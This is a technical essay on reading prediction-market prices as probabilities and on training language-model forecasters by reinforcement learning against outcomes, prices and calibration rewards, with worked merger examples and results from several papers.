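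*Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski 2005) models traders who care only about expected profit and put their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. If the price of a Yes contract is m and a fraction F of the money goes to Yes, that money buys F/m Yes contracts for each dollar in the market, and the rest buys (1 − F)/(1 − m) No contracts. Every Yes contract needs a No contract on the other side, so the two quantities must be equal, which happens only if F = m. A price of 0.83 therefore shows that 83% of the money belongs to traders whose credence in Yes is above 0.83, but not how far above.

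If traders' budgets are unrelated to their beliefs, their average credence can lie anywhere between m² and 2m − m². For the merger, priced at 83 cents, that range is 0.69 to 0.97. So on Manski's assumptions, the traders could on average agree with an outsider who reports 0.69.

Few people bet everything they have on a small edge. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied to an earlier version of Manski's paper with a model of more cautious traders, whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth. A trader with wealth y and credence q then buys

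y(q − m) / (m(1 − m))

contracts, where a negative number means selling. Demand rises in a straight line with q, so purchases and sales cancel exactly when m equals the average credence, weighted by wealth. Take three traders with $1,000 each and credences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.74. At 83 cents the first buys 496 contracts, the second buys 142 and the third sells 638. If the first trader had $3,000, the price would rise to about 86 cents, although nobody had learned anything.

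For most other attitudes to risk, Wolfers and Zitzewitz find that the price stays within about a percentage point of the average credence, as long as credences span no more than about ten points. Wider disagreement makes the gap larger, particularly near 0 and 1. They also applied the model to the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, when a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents and polls showed that about 62% of people thought Bush the likelier winner. Every distribution of beliefs they fitted to these two facts had an average close to 0.55. This result depends on the assumption that poll respondents and traders held similar beliefs.

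Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) calls Manski's result "something of a red herring", because supporters of prediction markets claim only that the price predicts events well, and Manski offers no better way of combining what traders know. This reply is fair, and an average of beliefs is also not the ideal forecast. Suppose two traders each hear a separate tip about the vote, and both tips are favourable. Each tip is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each trader's credence is 0.83, so the average is too, but someone who had heard both tips would have a credence of 0.88. The price reaches 0.88 only if the traders draw the right conclusions from each other's trades.

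### What else goes into a price

Fees leave small pricing errors uncorrected. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studies Kalshi, a federally licensed US prediction market. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged traders who accepted someone else's offer 0.07 × m(1 − m) per contract, where m is the price in dollars, and rounded the total up to the next cent. At 83 cents the fee is about one cent, so a trader who thinks the contract is worth 83.5 cents has no reason to buy. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* starts from a model in which the price equals the true probability when trading is free. In that model, the two remain equal if both sides pay the same trading fee, but generally not if the fee is charged on winnings.

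A thinly traded contract may have no single price. In May 2025, a Kalshi contract on US inflation offered Yes at 32 cents and No at 72 cents. Buying No at 72 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 28. Only $33.60 worth of Yes was available at 32 cents. Kalshi's page displayed the last trade, 28%, but a reader could have taken anything from 28% to 32% as the market's probability. Half of the contracts that Bürgi and colleagues studied had each attracted less than about $9,000, even after they dropped those below $1,000.

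Money tied up in a contract also has other uses. Suppose a contract on a near-certain event resolves in a year, Yes costs 97 cents and the exchange pays no interest. A trader with a credence of 0.99 would expect to earn about 2% by buying, less than in a bank account that pays 4%. The price can therefore stay too low for a long time. Page and Clemen found that an older exchange, InTrade, underpriced favourites and overpriced long shots when the closing date was far off, and they attributed the pattern to traders discounting later payoffs.

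Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that the event affects traders' wealth only through the contract. A merger easily violates this assumption. Shareholders in the target company lose money if the deal collapses, so they may buy No as insurance and pay more than its expected payout. That would push the price of Yes below the probability they assign to the deal closing.

Finally, a contract pays out on a ruling, and the ruling can differ from what a casual reader thinks happened. On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome, anyone can dispute it, and holders of a digital token called UMA vote on disputes. Astral Codex Ten complains that traders exploit wording that fails to match the ordinary meaning of a question. Such cases seem rare for well-defined events: when Fan and colleagues decided contracts by the date of the first qualifying news report, they reproduced the platform's ruling in 98% of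 cases. If one ruling in fifty went the wrong way, a contract on an event with a probability of 0.83 would be worth

0.98 × 0.83 + 0.02 × 0.17 = 0.817

A forecaster scored on the same ruling should make the same adjustment, so this difference is an error only for readers who want to know about the event itself.

### How well recent prices match outcomes

The best-known error in betting prices is the favourite–longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little. Bürgi and colleagues find it in 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. Buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. Their fitted line for the gap between winning percentage and price, both in points, is

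gap = −1.736 + 0.034 × price

By this line, a 5-cent contract wins about 3.4% of the time, so its buyers lose on average roughly a third of their stake before fees, which can ruin someone who keeps buying long shots. An 83-cent contract wins about 84% of the time, so the bias barely changes how one should read the merger price.

On Polymarket, the size and even the direction of the bias depend on how the results are weighted. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examines 588 million trades. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% of the money spent, although the margin of error includes zero. The loss was 6.3% when each contract counted equally, but long shots gained 4.1% when related contracts were grouped by event and each event counted equally. Events with dozens of contracts tended to have the worst long shots, and these events dominate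 the average when each contract counts equally.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) finds that how often events happen at a given price depends on the subject and the time left. Across trades on Kalshi, events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather. For political contracts in their last week, Le estimates that a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 83%. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) reports that Kalshi sports prices were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but became sharply miscalibrated as expiry approached.

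A developer cannot derive a single correction from these findings. Le's political adjustment would raise the merger's 0.83 to about 0.95, while the line from Bürgi and colleagues would raise it only to 0.84. Bürgi and colleagues also found a weaker bias in politics than in most other categories. Le counts every trade, whereas Bürgi and colleagues count at most one price per contract per day, so a few heavily traded contests may explain part of the difference. Le estimates that roughly half of the variation between subjects, horizons and trade sizes is noise. A merger that depends on a regulator's vote also doesn't fit clearly into any of the categories.

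In 2025 Polymarket reported that 90.4% of its markets were on the correct side of 50% a month before resolution. But 74% of its yes-or-no markets resolve No, so a low price is usually on the correct side. Fan and colleagues instead collected 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that did happen. Among the events whose main contract was already trading one day before the first news report, only 56% had a price of 50 cents or more. For 51 scheduled central-bank decisions, the figure was 100%.

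That 56% shows how little warning readers got, but it does not prove that the prices were wrong. Looking only at events that happened makes every low price look like a mistake. In the merger example, the traders use their tip perfectly, yet for a quarter of the deals that close, the price beforehand is still 0.46.

### Prices that moved before an announcement

The 2025 Nobel Peace Prize is close to a real version of the secret vote. The five-member committee had made its decision on Monday 6 October, according to local media cited in Bloomberg Government's *Unusual Polymarket Bets on Peace Prize Winner Spur Probe* (2025). The announcement was due on Friday. Washington Examiner's *Polymarket odds skyrocketed for Maria Corina Machado* (2025) gives the prices for the eventual winner, converted here to Norwegian time:

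| Time in Oslo | Price |
|---|---|
| Friday, midnight | About 3% |
| Friday, around 2 a.m. | As high as 73.5% |
| Friday, just before the announcement at around 11 a.m. | About 70% |

The price stayed far below the full-state chance for more than three days, since that chance was almost 1 once the committee had chosen. An outside forecaster on Thursday evening should still have reported about 3% if the public evidence about the candidates supported that. That forecast's Brier score would have been 0.94, close to the worst possible, even though the forecaster had made no error of judgement.

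After the jump, the right forecast depends on whether the forecaster could see the price. A forecaster that had only the previous day's news articles had no reason to change its probability. One that saw the surge had to estimate how much more likely the surge was if Machado had won than if someone else had. Raising the probability from 3% to 70% requires a ratio of about 75. That is plausible, because a leak would mostly raise the price of the true winner, while a false rumour could raise anyone's. The remaining 30% allowed for a rumour or a trader willing to lose money. The Nobel Institute later named cyber espionage as the most likely cause, according to Bloomberg Government's *Norway Suspects Espionage in Nobel Peace Prize Winner Breach* (2025).

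The price was much less informative before the US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026. Polymarket's contract for a strike by that date traded near 60 cents on 30 January, at 20 cents a week before the strike and at 7 cents the day before. *ForesightFlow* (2026) reports that six new accounts bought shares in the final hours at prices as low as ten cents and made about $1.2 million. Orders to strike had presumably gone out by then, so the buyers may have known a settled fact that the previous day's price gave almost no sign of.

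An outsider should have given about 0.07 on 27 February for a strike by the next day, unless it had reason to distrust the market. It should have given a much higher probability for a strike by the end of the year, since the contract for that date had cost 75 cents a week earlier. Traders expected a strike but had the date wrong. Fan and colleagues estimate that only about an eighth of the information in such prices concerns when an event will happen.

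Sudden rises can also mislead. On 14 January, the contract for a strike on Iran by the end of that month reached 78 cents, and it resolved No. A sudden rise is more trustworthy when it concerns a single decision that has already been made and could be leaked, as with the Nobel prize, than when officials can still change their minds.

A few traders seem to be responsible for most of the hidden information that reaches prices. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites a finding by Gómez-Cram and colleagues that about 3% of Polymarket accounts cause most of the movement of prices towards the outcome. Some of these traders may be using secret information. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) reports that in April 2026 US prosecutors charged an army master sergeant with using classified information about that January's operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000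 in thirteen Polymarket trades. But watching such accounts doesn't seem to help outsiders much. When Fan and colleagues used recent purchases by large, new or skilled accounts as well as current prices, their predictions of events within one or three days either hardly improved or got worse.

### Evidence, benchmark or answer key

A developer can use a price as evidence by putting it in the forecaster's prompt. ForecastBench has tested its own baseline models with and without the price on identical questions. Dominus puts their typical scores at 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. On this scale, Epoch AI explains, 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so the models lost some of the gain by altering it.

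Using the market price as a benchmark shows what a forecaster adds to it. ForecastBench's comparison is slightly harsh on forecasters, because it subtracts the Brier score of a price ten days newer than the one in the prompt. On resolved questions where both prices are known, the older price had an average Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. But 442 of the 527 entries that Dominus tested did significantly worse than even the older price they were shown.

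A benchmark can also treat the market price as the correct answer, so that forecasters lose points for any departure from it. ForecastBench originally scored forecasts on unresolved market questions against the crowd's current forecast, but it appears to have stopped. The superforecasters of 2024 answered 90 market questions, of which 57 had resolved by August 2026. Dominus recalculated their market score from those 57 and got 75.58, compared with the published 75.6. If unresolved questions still counted, the two scores probably wouldn't match so closely.

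### Scoring against a stand-in

An answer key made of prices does not always reward dishonesty. Jens Witkowski and colleagues introduced what they call proxy scoring rules in 2017, so that tournaments could score forecasts before events resolve. Such a rule replaces the outcome with a stand-in, for instance a price or an average of other people's forecasts. If the score is the squared difference between the report p and the price m, then

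expected score = (p − expected price)² + variance of the price

The forecaster cannot change the variance, so it does best by reporting the price it expects. Honest reporting is therefore optimal when the price the forecaster expects, given its evidence, equals its credence. The merger outsider meets this condition. It does not know whether the tip was favourable, so it expects a price of 0.69 on average and reports 0.69.

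Scoring against prices also requires fewer mergers than scoring against outcomes. Suppose a tournament wants to show that a forecaster who says 0.69 is better than one who says 0.9. The expected difference between their scores is 0.0441 either way. But the variance of the price is 0.0330, compared with 0.2139 for the outcome, so the tournament would need about a sixth as many mergers to show the difference equally clearly with prices.

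The condition fails if prices are biased in a way the forecaster can foresee, and it generally fails if the forecaster knows something the traders do not. The table shows scores for the same three reporters against outcomes and against prices.

| Who reports | Expected score against the outcome | Expected score against the price |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who copies the price | 0.1809 | 0 |
| Outsider | 0.2139 | 0.0330 |
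| Insider | 0.1110 | 0.0699 |

Lower scores are better, so the price-based score ranks the insider last, although the insider is the best of the three forecasters. To score well, the insider would have to guess the price. After a no vote the insider's credence is 0.2, but the tip is wrong a fifth of the time and the expected price is 0.53, so reporting 0.53 gives the best expected score. Scoring against the price works well enough for forecasters who know less than the market, but it can't identify a forecaster who knows more than the market or reward one for learning more.

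### Deferring to the price

The ForecastBench evidence suggests that most forecasters who can see a liquid market would do better to copy its price than to overrule it. Traders may have heard something about the outcome, and the forecaster usually cannot tell whether they have. An unexplained 14-point gap between the forecaster's estimate and the price is itself a reason to suspect a leak.

There is some evidence on the other side. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, reports that a founder said an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. People with losing systems have less reason to talk about them, and the founder did not expect to repeat the result. Such profits are also compatible with the poor ForecastBench results, because a trader can wait for the few contracts that look badly priced, while ForecastBench scores a forecaster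 on hundreds of questions that the forecaster did not choose.

Even a forecaster that is less accurate than the market can improve on the market price by combining it with information the traders lack. Suppose the forecaster has read the newspaper article on the staff's recommendation and the traders have not. The article alone supports a probability of 0.76 or 0.48, depending on what it reports, and gives an expected Brier score of 0.1992, which is worse than the price's 0.1809. If the tip is equally reliable whatever the staff advised, combining the article with the price gives an expected score of 0.1733, which is better than either alone.

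To combine the documents and the price properly, the forecaster has to judge what the traders already know, not just average the two probabilities. If the staff recommended approval and the price is 83 cents, the evidence together supports 0.86. This is higher than both the price and the 0.76 supported by the documents alone, because the article and the tip are separate reasons to expect a yes vote. If the traders had read the article too, the price would already be 86 cents, and raising the forecast further would count the article twice. The forecaster can help readers by reporting both 0.76 from the documents alone and 0.86 after seeing the price, since a reader who has only the second number can't tell how much of it came from the market.

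## Training on realised outcomes

A model can be trained on the outcome of any resolved question, including questions that have no market price. The merger question can only resolve to 1 or 0, but a model trained on enough such outcomes can learn to report 0.69.

### One question through the training loop

*Forecasting with RL* is a public recipe for this kind of training from Thinking Machines, which runs a model-training service. One of its questions is whether Real Madrid will beat Paris Saint-Germain in July 2025. The prompt contains the resolution rule, the closing time, and summaries of six sources available the day before the market closed, but not the market price. The model has to answer with a single number between 0 and 1.

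The same procedure would work like this for the merger:

1. The developer writes a prompt with the question and documents dated before the forecast.
2. The model answers the prompt several times. It picks each word partly at random, so its answers vary. The recipe collects 32 forecasts per question, but suppose here that there are four: 0.50, 0.69, 0.83 and 0.90.
3. A program gives each forecast its negative Brier score as a reward. If the deal closed, the rewards are −0.25, −0.096, −0.029 and −0.01.
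4. The program subtracts the group's average reward, here −0.096, from each reward. The result is the forecast's advantage.
5. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Text that led to a positive advantage becomes more likely, and text that led to a negative one becomes less likely.

| Forecast | Advantage if the deal closes | Advantage if it does not | Average over many such mergers |
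|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.154 | +0.306 | −0.011 |
| 0.69 | 0.000 | +0.080 | +0.025 |
| 0.83 | +0.067 | −0.133 | +0.005 |
| 0.90 | +0.086 | −0.254 | −0.019 |

The update favours 0.90 most if the deal closes and 0.50 most if it does not. The average update over many such mergers, 69% of which close, favours 0.69.

This comparison within a group is the central idea of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. Some older methods train a second model to predict the reward and compare each answer's reward with that prediction. GRPO doesn't need the second model, and Levy says that omitting it cuts memory use by about 40%.

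The recipe trains on 1,024 questions and tests on 256 later ones. Over 128 updates, Qwen3.8-27B's Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.171, and GLM-5.3's improved from 0.205 to 0.153. Always answering with the share of training questions that resolved Yes would have scored 0.229. The improvement was not steady, and Qwen3.8-27B was back at 0.193 after 96 updates, so the result depends partly on when the developer stops training.

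### How a 0-or-1 label teaches a probability

Imagine a simpler forecaster with a single adjustable number, p, that it reports for every merger like ours. Its reward is −(p − y)², where y is the resolution, and the slope of the reward is

2(y − p)

Training moves p up when the slope is positive and down when it is negative. If p is 0.9, each closing pulls it up with a strength of 0.2 and each failure pulls it down with a strength of 1.8. Over 100 mergers the total is

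69 × 0.2 − 31 × 1.8 = 13.8 − 55.8 = −42

so p falls. At 0.69 the pulls cancel:

69 × 0.62 − 31 × 1.38 = 42.78 − 42.78 = 0

If the event happens with probability q in such cases, the average pull on p is 2(q − p), which is zero only when p = q. Each resolution still pulls p towards 0 or 1 when p = q, but these pulls cancel out on average.

Here q is the fraction of deals that close among the cases the forecaster treats alike. A language model can learn to treat cases differently when its evidence differs. Deals close more often after a favourable staff recommendation than after an unfavourable one, so if some prompts include the newspaper article about the recommendation, training will pull the model's reports towards 0.76 when it was favourable and 0.48 when it was unfavourable. No prompt includes the sealed vote, so training cannot pull the reports towards 0.9 after a yes and 0.2 after a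 no.

Repeating questions during training can change the probability the model learns to report. A model that sees the same merger again may memorise how it ended. It then treats that merger as a separate case, and training keeps pushing its forecast towards 1 or 0, depending on the outcome. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, report severe overfitting from repeated passes, so they show the model each question once, in date order. The Thinking Machines recipe makes two passes, but most of the improvement comes in the first.

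Learning from resolutions is also slow, because the wrong forecast often scores better on a single outcome. The average lead in score of 0.69 over 0.9 reaches twice its standard error only after nearly 80 mergers. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding a single outcome can also encourage reasoning that merely rationalises it. For example, if the deal closes, the update reinforces the argument "the vote was probably yes, so 0.9", and only later mergers that fail can correct this.

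In one of Levy's experiments, models that trained on resolutions and looked up evidence in old versions of Wikipedia articles ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy concluded that outcomes alone were too noisy for efficient training at that scale.

### Results from larger training runs

Larger training runs have done better. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, each paired with news headlines from before a random date while the market was open. They later added 100,000 questions generated by a language model from sources such as news articles. The table gives results on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, after sorting the forecasts by probability into ten groups.

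| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's much larger o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The trained model, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The same training method had reached 0.199 with only the first 10,000 questions. The further gain comes from the extra questions, combining seven forecasts, or both. Although the trained model was much less accurate than the market, its simulated bets of one share per question against the market price made a $52 profit, compared with $39 for o1.

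*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines by the forecasting company Mantic, describes training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen by that date?". Research agents collect the evidence in advance. The model then describes several scenarios and gives each a weight and a spread of possible dates. A program combines them into one probability. For the merger, the scenarios could be a yes vote with a weight of 0.7 and a no vote with a weight of 0.3.

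Mantic measured the results with a rescaled logarithmic score on which answering 50% to every question earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. This is like raising the typical probability it gave to the actual outcome from 65% to 69%. Without the prepared research and the scenario tools, training added only about 3 points. Some training questions came from after the test period, the second quarter of 2025, so the model may have picked up hints about that period.

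Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet, which searches for its own evidence, on 1,028 Polymarket events. The underlying model, GLM-4.5-Air, made 16 attempts at each of 3,965 combinations of event and date. The table gives Brier scores on two sets of later questions, Forecast-Dojo and FutureX. Many of these questions have more than two possible answers, and the scores are on Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2.

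| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| AlphaBet, trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, trained on several dates | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 0.497 |

On Forecast-Dojo, training on several dates helped early forecasts most. It improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the question closed, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. The multi-date version also had almost four times as many different forecasting tasks as the single-date version, so some of the benefit may come from the greater variety of tasks.

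To find out which skill had improved, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that AlphaBet and the untrained model had each found and gave them to other models. Every model forecast better with AlphaBet's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. When AlphaBet and the untrained model used the same articles, AlphaBet's forecasts were better by about 0.06. Training therefore seems to have reduced the reporting gap much more than the information gap. AlphaBet was better by 0.035 even when neither model had any articles, so part of the gain does not depend on reading evidence well. On Forecast-Dojo, AlphaBet's logarithmic score was still 0.40 worse than that of the human crowd forecast, compared with 0.73 worse before training.

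### Which scoring rule to train on

All strictly proper scoring rules have the same best report, but in practice training ends before the model reaches it. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b with five rules, using the same 7,076 questions and the same settings each time. They then tested each version on 965 other questions.

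| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8), weighted towards low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8), weighted towards 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 |

The last rule did worst on both measures. A plausible reason is that it concentrates on forecasts near 50% and penalises errors in low forecasts only lightly. Many of the right forecasts were low, because only 28.5% of the test questions resolved Yes. The smaller differences in the table are less reliable, because the main comparison has only one training run per rule. When Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues repeated the Brier and logarithmic runs, small differences in overall performance varied from run to run.

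Training stability may matter more in choosing between those two. Mantic found training steadier with the Brier score, possibly because that score is bounded, so a single confident mistake cannot dominate an update.

### How GRPO can change the target

After subtracting the group's average reward, the original version of GRPO also divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps updates similar in size across questions, but it also changes which forecast gets the highest reward.

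Suppose a group contains only two forecasts of the merger, 0.69 and 0.90. If the deal closes, 0.90 scores better by 0.0861. If it does not, 0.90 scores worse by 0.3339. Without the division, the average advantage of 0.90 is −0.022, so training moves the model away from it. With the division, the better forecast always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference in score. The average advantage of 0.90 becomes

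0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × (−1) = +0.38

so training now favours the overconfident report. It wins more often, and the division has removed the information that its losses are much larger.

Ye and colleagues derive the new target for large groups. Let q(k) be the probability of outcome k on the model's evidence. Let σₖ be the standard deviation of the rewards among the model's forecasts when k happens, and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. Instead of q(k), the update favours a report proportional to

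q(k) / (σₖ + ε)

This equals q(k) only if the spread of rewards is the same for every outcome. If the spread in the merger is twice as large for "no" as for "yes", and ε is negligible, the target for "yes" becomes

0.69 / (0.69 + 0.31/2) = 0.69 / 0.845 = 0.82

If the forecasts cluster tightly around p, a small difference between two of them changes the Brier score in proportion to 1 − p when the deal closes and to p when it does not. The spread of scores when the deal does not close is therefore p/(1 − p) times the spread when it does. This ratio is 2.2 when p is 0.69, so a factor of about two is realistic. The logarithmic score gives the same ratio.

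The target then changes as the model's reports change. Once the reports reach 0.82, the ratio is 4.6 and the new target is 0.91. The target's odds (the probability of yes divided by the probability of no) are always the evidence's odds multiplied by the current report's odds. So if the evidence favours yes at all, the target is always above the current report and the report keeps climbing, while evidence that favours no keeps it falling.

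In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), Bereket and Leskovec found this in practice. They generated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, gave each category a random probability of a yes, and trained a very small model that could answer anything from 0.01 to 0.99. With the division, the model learned to answer 0.99 for every category with a probability above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. They also trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in cells. These experiments had already taken place, so the answers were fixed but hidden from the model.

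| Training method | Calibration error, synthetic data | Accuracy, synthetic data | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the division | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without it | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |

The 0.239 is about what one would expect, because random probabilities above one half average 0.75, so answering 0.99 for all of them is off by 0.24 on average. Accuracy here is the share of questions on which the model favoured the outcome that occurred. Moving a forecast from 0.69 to 0.99 does not change accuracy, so a developer who tracks only accuracy will not notice the problem.

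Forecasting systems show the same effect. When Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division by the standard deviation of rewards. One overconfident answer reads "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". In AlphaBet, the division gradually worsened both the Brier and logarithmic scores, whichever was used as the reward, but hardly changed accuracy.

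Ye and colleagues note that their formula describes a single moment in training and assumes that all the forecasts in a group use the same evidence. This assumption doesn't hold for AlphaBet, whose attempts each gather their own evidence. Ye and colleagues also note that with more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can flatten a forecast or move probability between outcomes instead of making the forecast more extreme.

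The remedy is to leave out the division, as Mantic does and as Ye and colleagues do. Subtracting the group average is harmless, because it doesn't change the direction of the expected update and shrinks it only slightly, to 15/16 of its size in a group of sixteen. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues also leave out the common penalty for moving far from the original model, because with it, training has to balance accuracy against similarity to that model. A small penalty need not do much harm, since the well-calibrated gene model was trained with one.

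Levy kept the division. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets this and says it weakens the thesis's results on outcome-based training. But the division may not explain the result of the Wikipedia experiment, because it normally pushes yes-or-no forecasts towards 0 and 1, whereas Levy's models settled at 50%.

### When the answer is already fixed

The merger can still succeed or fail after the regulator's vote, whereas the answer to a mathematics problem or trivia question is already settled. Given all the facts, the chance that a particular answer is correct is 1 or 0, so any uncertainty comes from the model's limited knowledge or reasoning.

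Developers usually train models on such questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which gives the model no reason to admit uncertainty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and a probability p that the answer is correct. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

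c − (p − c)²

Suppose an answer has a probability q of being correct on the model's evidence. As with any forecast, the best report is p = q. The expected reward is then

q − q(1 − q) = q²

This rises with q, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating honestly how likely it is.

The logarithmic score would not work in the same formula, because the model could earn more by giving a wrong answer on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated probability of 0 would earn 0.

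Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. These questions are much like the regulator's sealed vote, since the answer exists but the model cannot see the evidence for it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from this version and also tested it on six other question sets.

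| Training reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

In another experiment, on mathematics, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and barely changed accuracy. Its probabilities are much less reliable on unfamiliar material, where the average error was still 0.21. A separate model trained to judge the first model's answers did about as well on mathematics and slightly worse on HotpotQA, where its error was 0.07.

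Training therefore does not push the model's probabilities to 0 or 1 just because the answers are fixed. If 69% of a group of answers are correct and the model cannot distinguish them from the incorrect ones, the pulls cancel at 0.69, as they do for the merger. The reward does not depend on whether an answer was undecided or settled but unknown, so this training cannot teach a model to distinguish the two cases.

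### Open-ended forecasts

Some forecasting questions, such as who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, require both an answer and a probability. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to write roughly 52,000 such questions from news articles. They compared three rewards for these open-ended questions, then trained OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters, on them and 2,000 yes-or-no questions.

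Training that rewarded only correctness made the model's probabilities so poor that its average score under the RLCR formula fell below zero. It could have scored zero by always giving a wrong answer and assigning it a probability of 0.

With the second reward, the RLCR formula itself, the model answered "Unknown", with a probability near 0, in about 40% of cases. It did so because a guess with probability q of being right has an expected reward of q². A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns only 0.0025 on average, so the model has almost no incentive to make one.

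The third reward was the RLCR formula plus another point for a correct answer. This raises the expected reward to q + q², so the same guess earns 0.0525 on average. The extra point does not depend on the stated probability, so reporting honestly is still the best choice. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, accuracy improved, and the RLCR score did not get worse.

Chandak and colleagues chose the third reward for the final model. On 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, the model got a better RLCR score than the much larger gpt-oss-120b. Its calibration also improved on three tests of factual knowledge and reasoning, where every answer was already fixed.

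## Training on prices and other estimated probabilities

A resolution is a noisy label, because a deal that deserved a forecast of 0.69 resolves as 1 or 0. A developer can instead train on a probability, such as the market price on the forecast date. In the merger example, that price is 0.83 or 0.46, depending on the traders' tip. The forecaster's evidence supports neither number, yet training on such prices can still teach the model to report 0.69.

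### Why different labels teach the same number

As the previous sections showed, a forecaster scored against a price under a squared penalty does best by reporting the price it expects. The same holds for any label, so a model learns to report the average label among cases it cannot tell apart.

Now suppose the labels come from someone who has seen everything the model has seen (E) and some further facts (S), and who labels each merger with the correct probability given both. By the law of iterated expectation,

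average over S of P(closes given E and S) = P(closes given E)

For example, if an insider's label is 0.9 when the vote is yes and 0.2 when it is no, and 70% of the votes are yes, the labels average 0.69. An outcome label is the extreme case, in which the further facts include how the deal ended.

| Label | Possible values | Average | Variance | Mergers needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
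| Outcome | 1 or 0 | 0.69 | 0.2139 | about 86 |
| Full-state chance, given the vote | 0.90 or 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.1029 | about 41 |
| Unbiased price | 0.83 or 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.0330 | about 13 |

So a model cannot become an insider by training on an insider's probabilities. It learns the same 0.69 as from outcomes, only sooner.

The insider's probabilities predict outcomes much better than the price does, but they are worse labels. They are three times as noisy as the price because they vary with a vote hidden from the model. The ideal label would come from a perfect judge who had read the same documents as the model. That judge would give 0.69 every time, so one label would be enough.

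### Labels that leave out what the model knows

The argument holds only if the label reflects everything the model has seen. If a developer labelled every merger with the historical closing rate of 85%, the labels would have no noise, but the model would learn to answer 0.85 regardless of what the filings contained.

Prices can fail in the same way. Suppose the model has read the newspaper article on the staff's recommendation but the traders have not. Suppose also that the tip is equally reliable whatever the staff advised.

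| Staff's advice | Correct forecast | Average price, which the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Approve (75%) | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Reject (25%) | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The price moves with the article only because the tip and the article both depend on the vote. A model trained on these prices therefore underuses the article and loses nearly half of the 0.0147 it could gain from reading it. Training on outcomes would teach it to report 0.76 and 0.48. This is one way that training on prices alone makes it hard to beat the market.

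### Biased prices and blended labels

If prices are on average 0.05 too high, for any of the reasons given earlier, the model learns to report 0.74. More data does not help, because the bias is in the average itself. The cost is small, at 0.05² or 0.0025 in expected Brier score, so a biased price can still be the better label when similar cases are scarce. With n similar mergers, the expected squared error of the learned probability is

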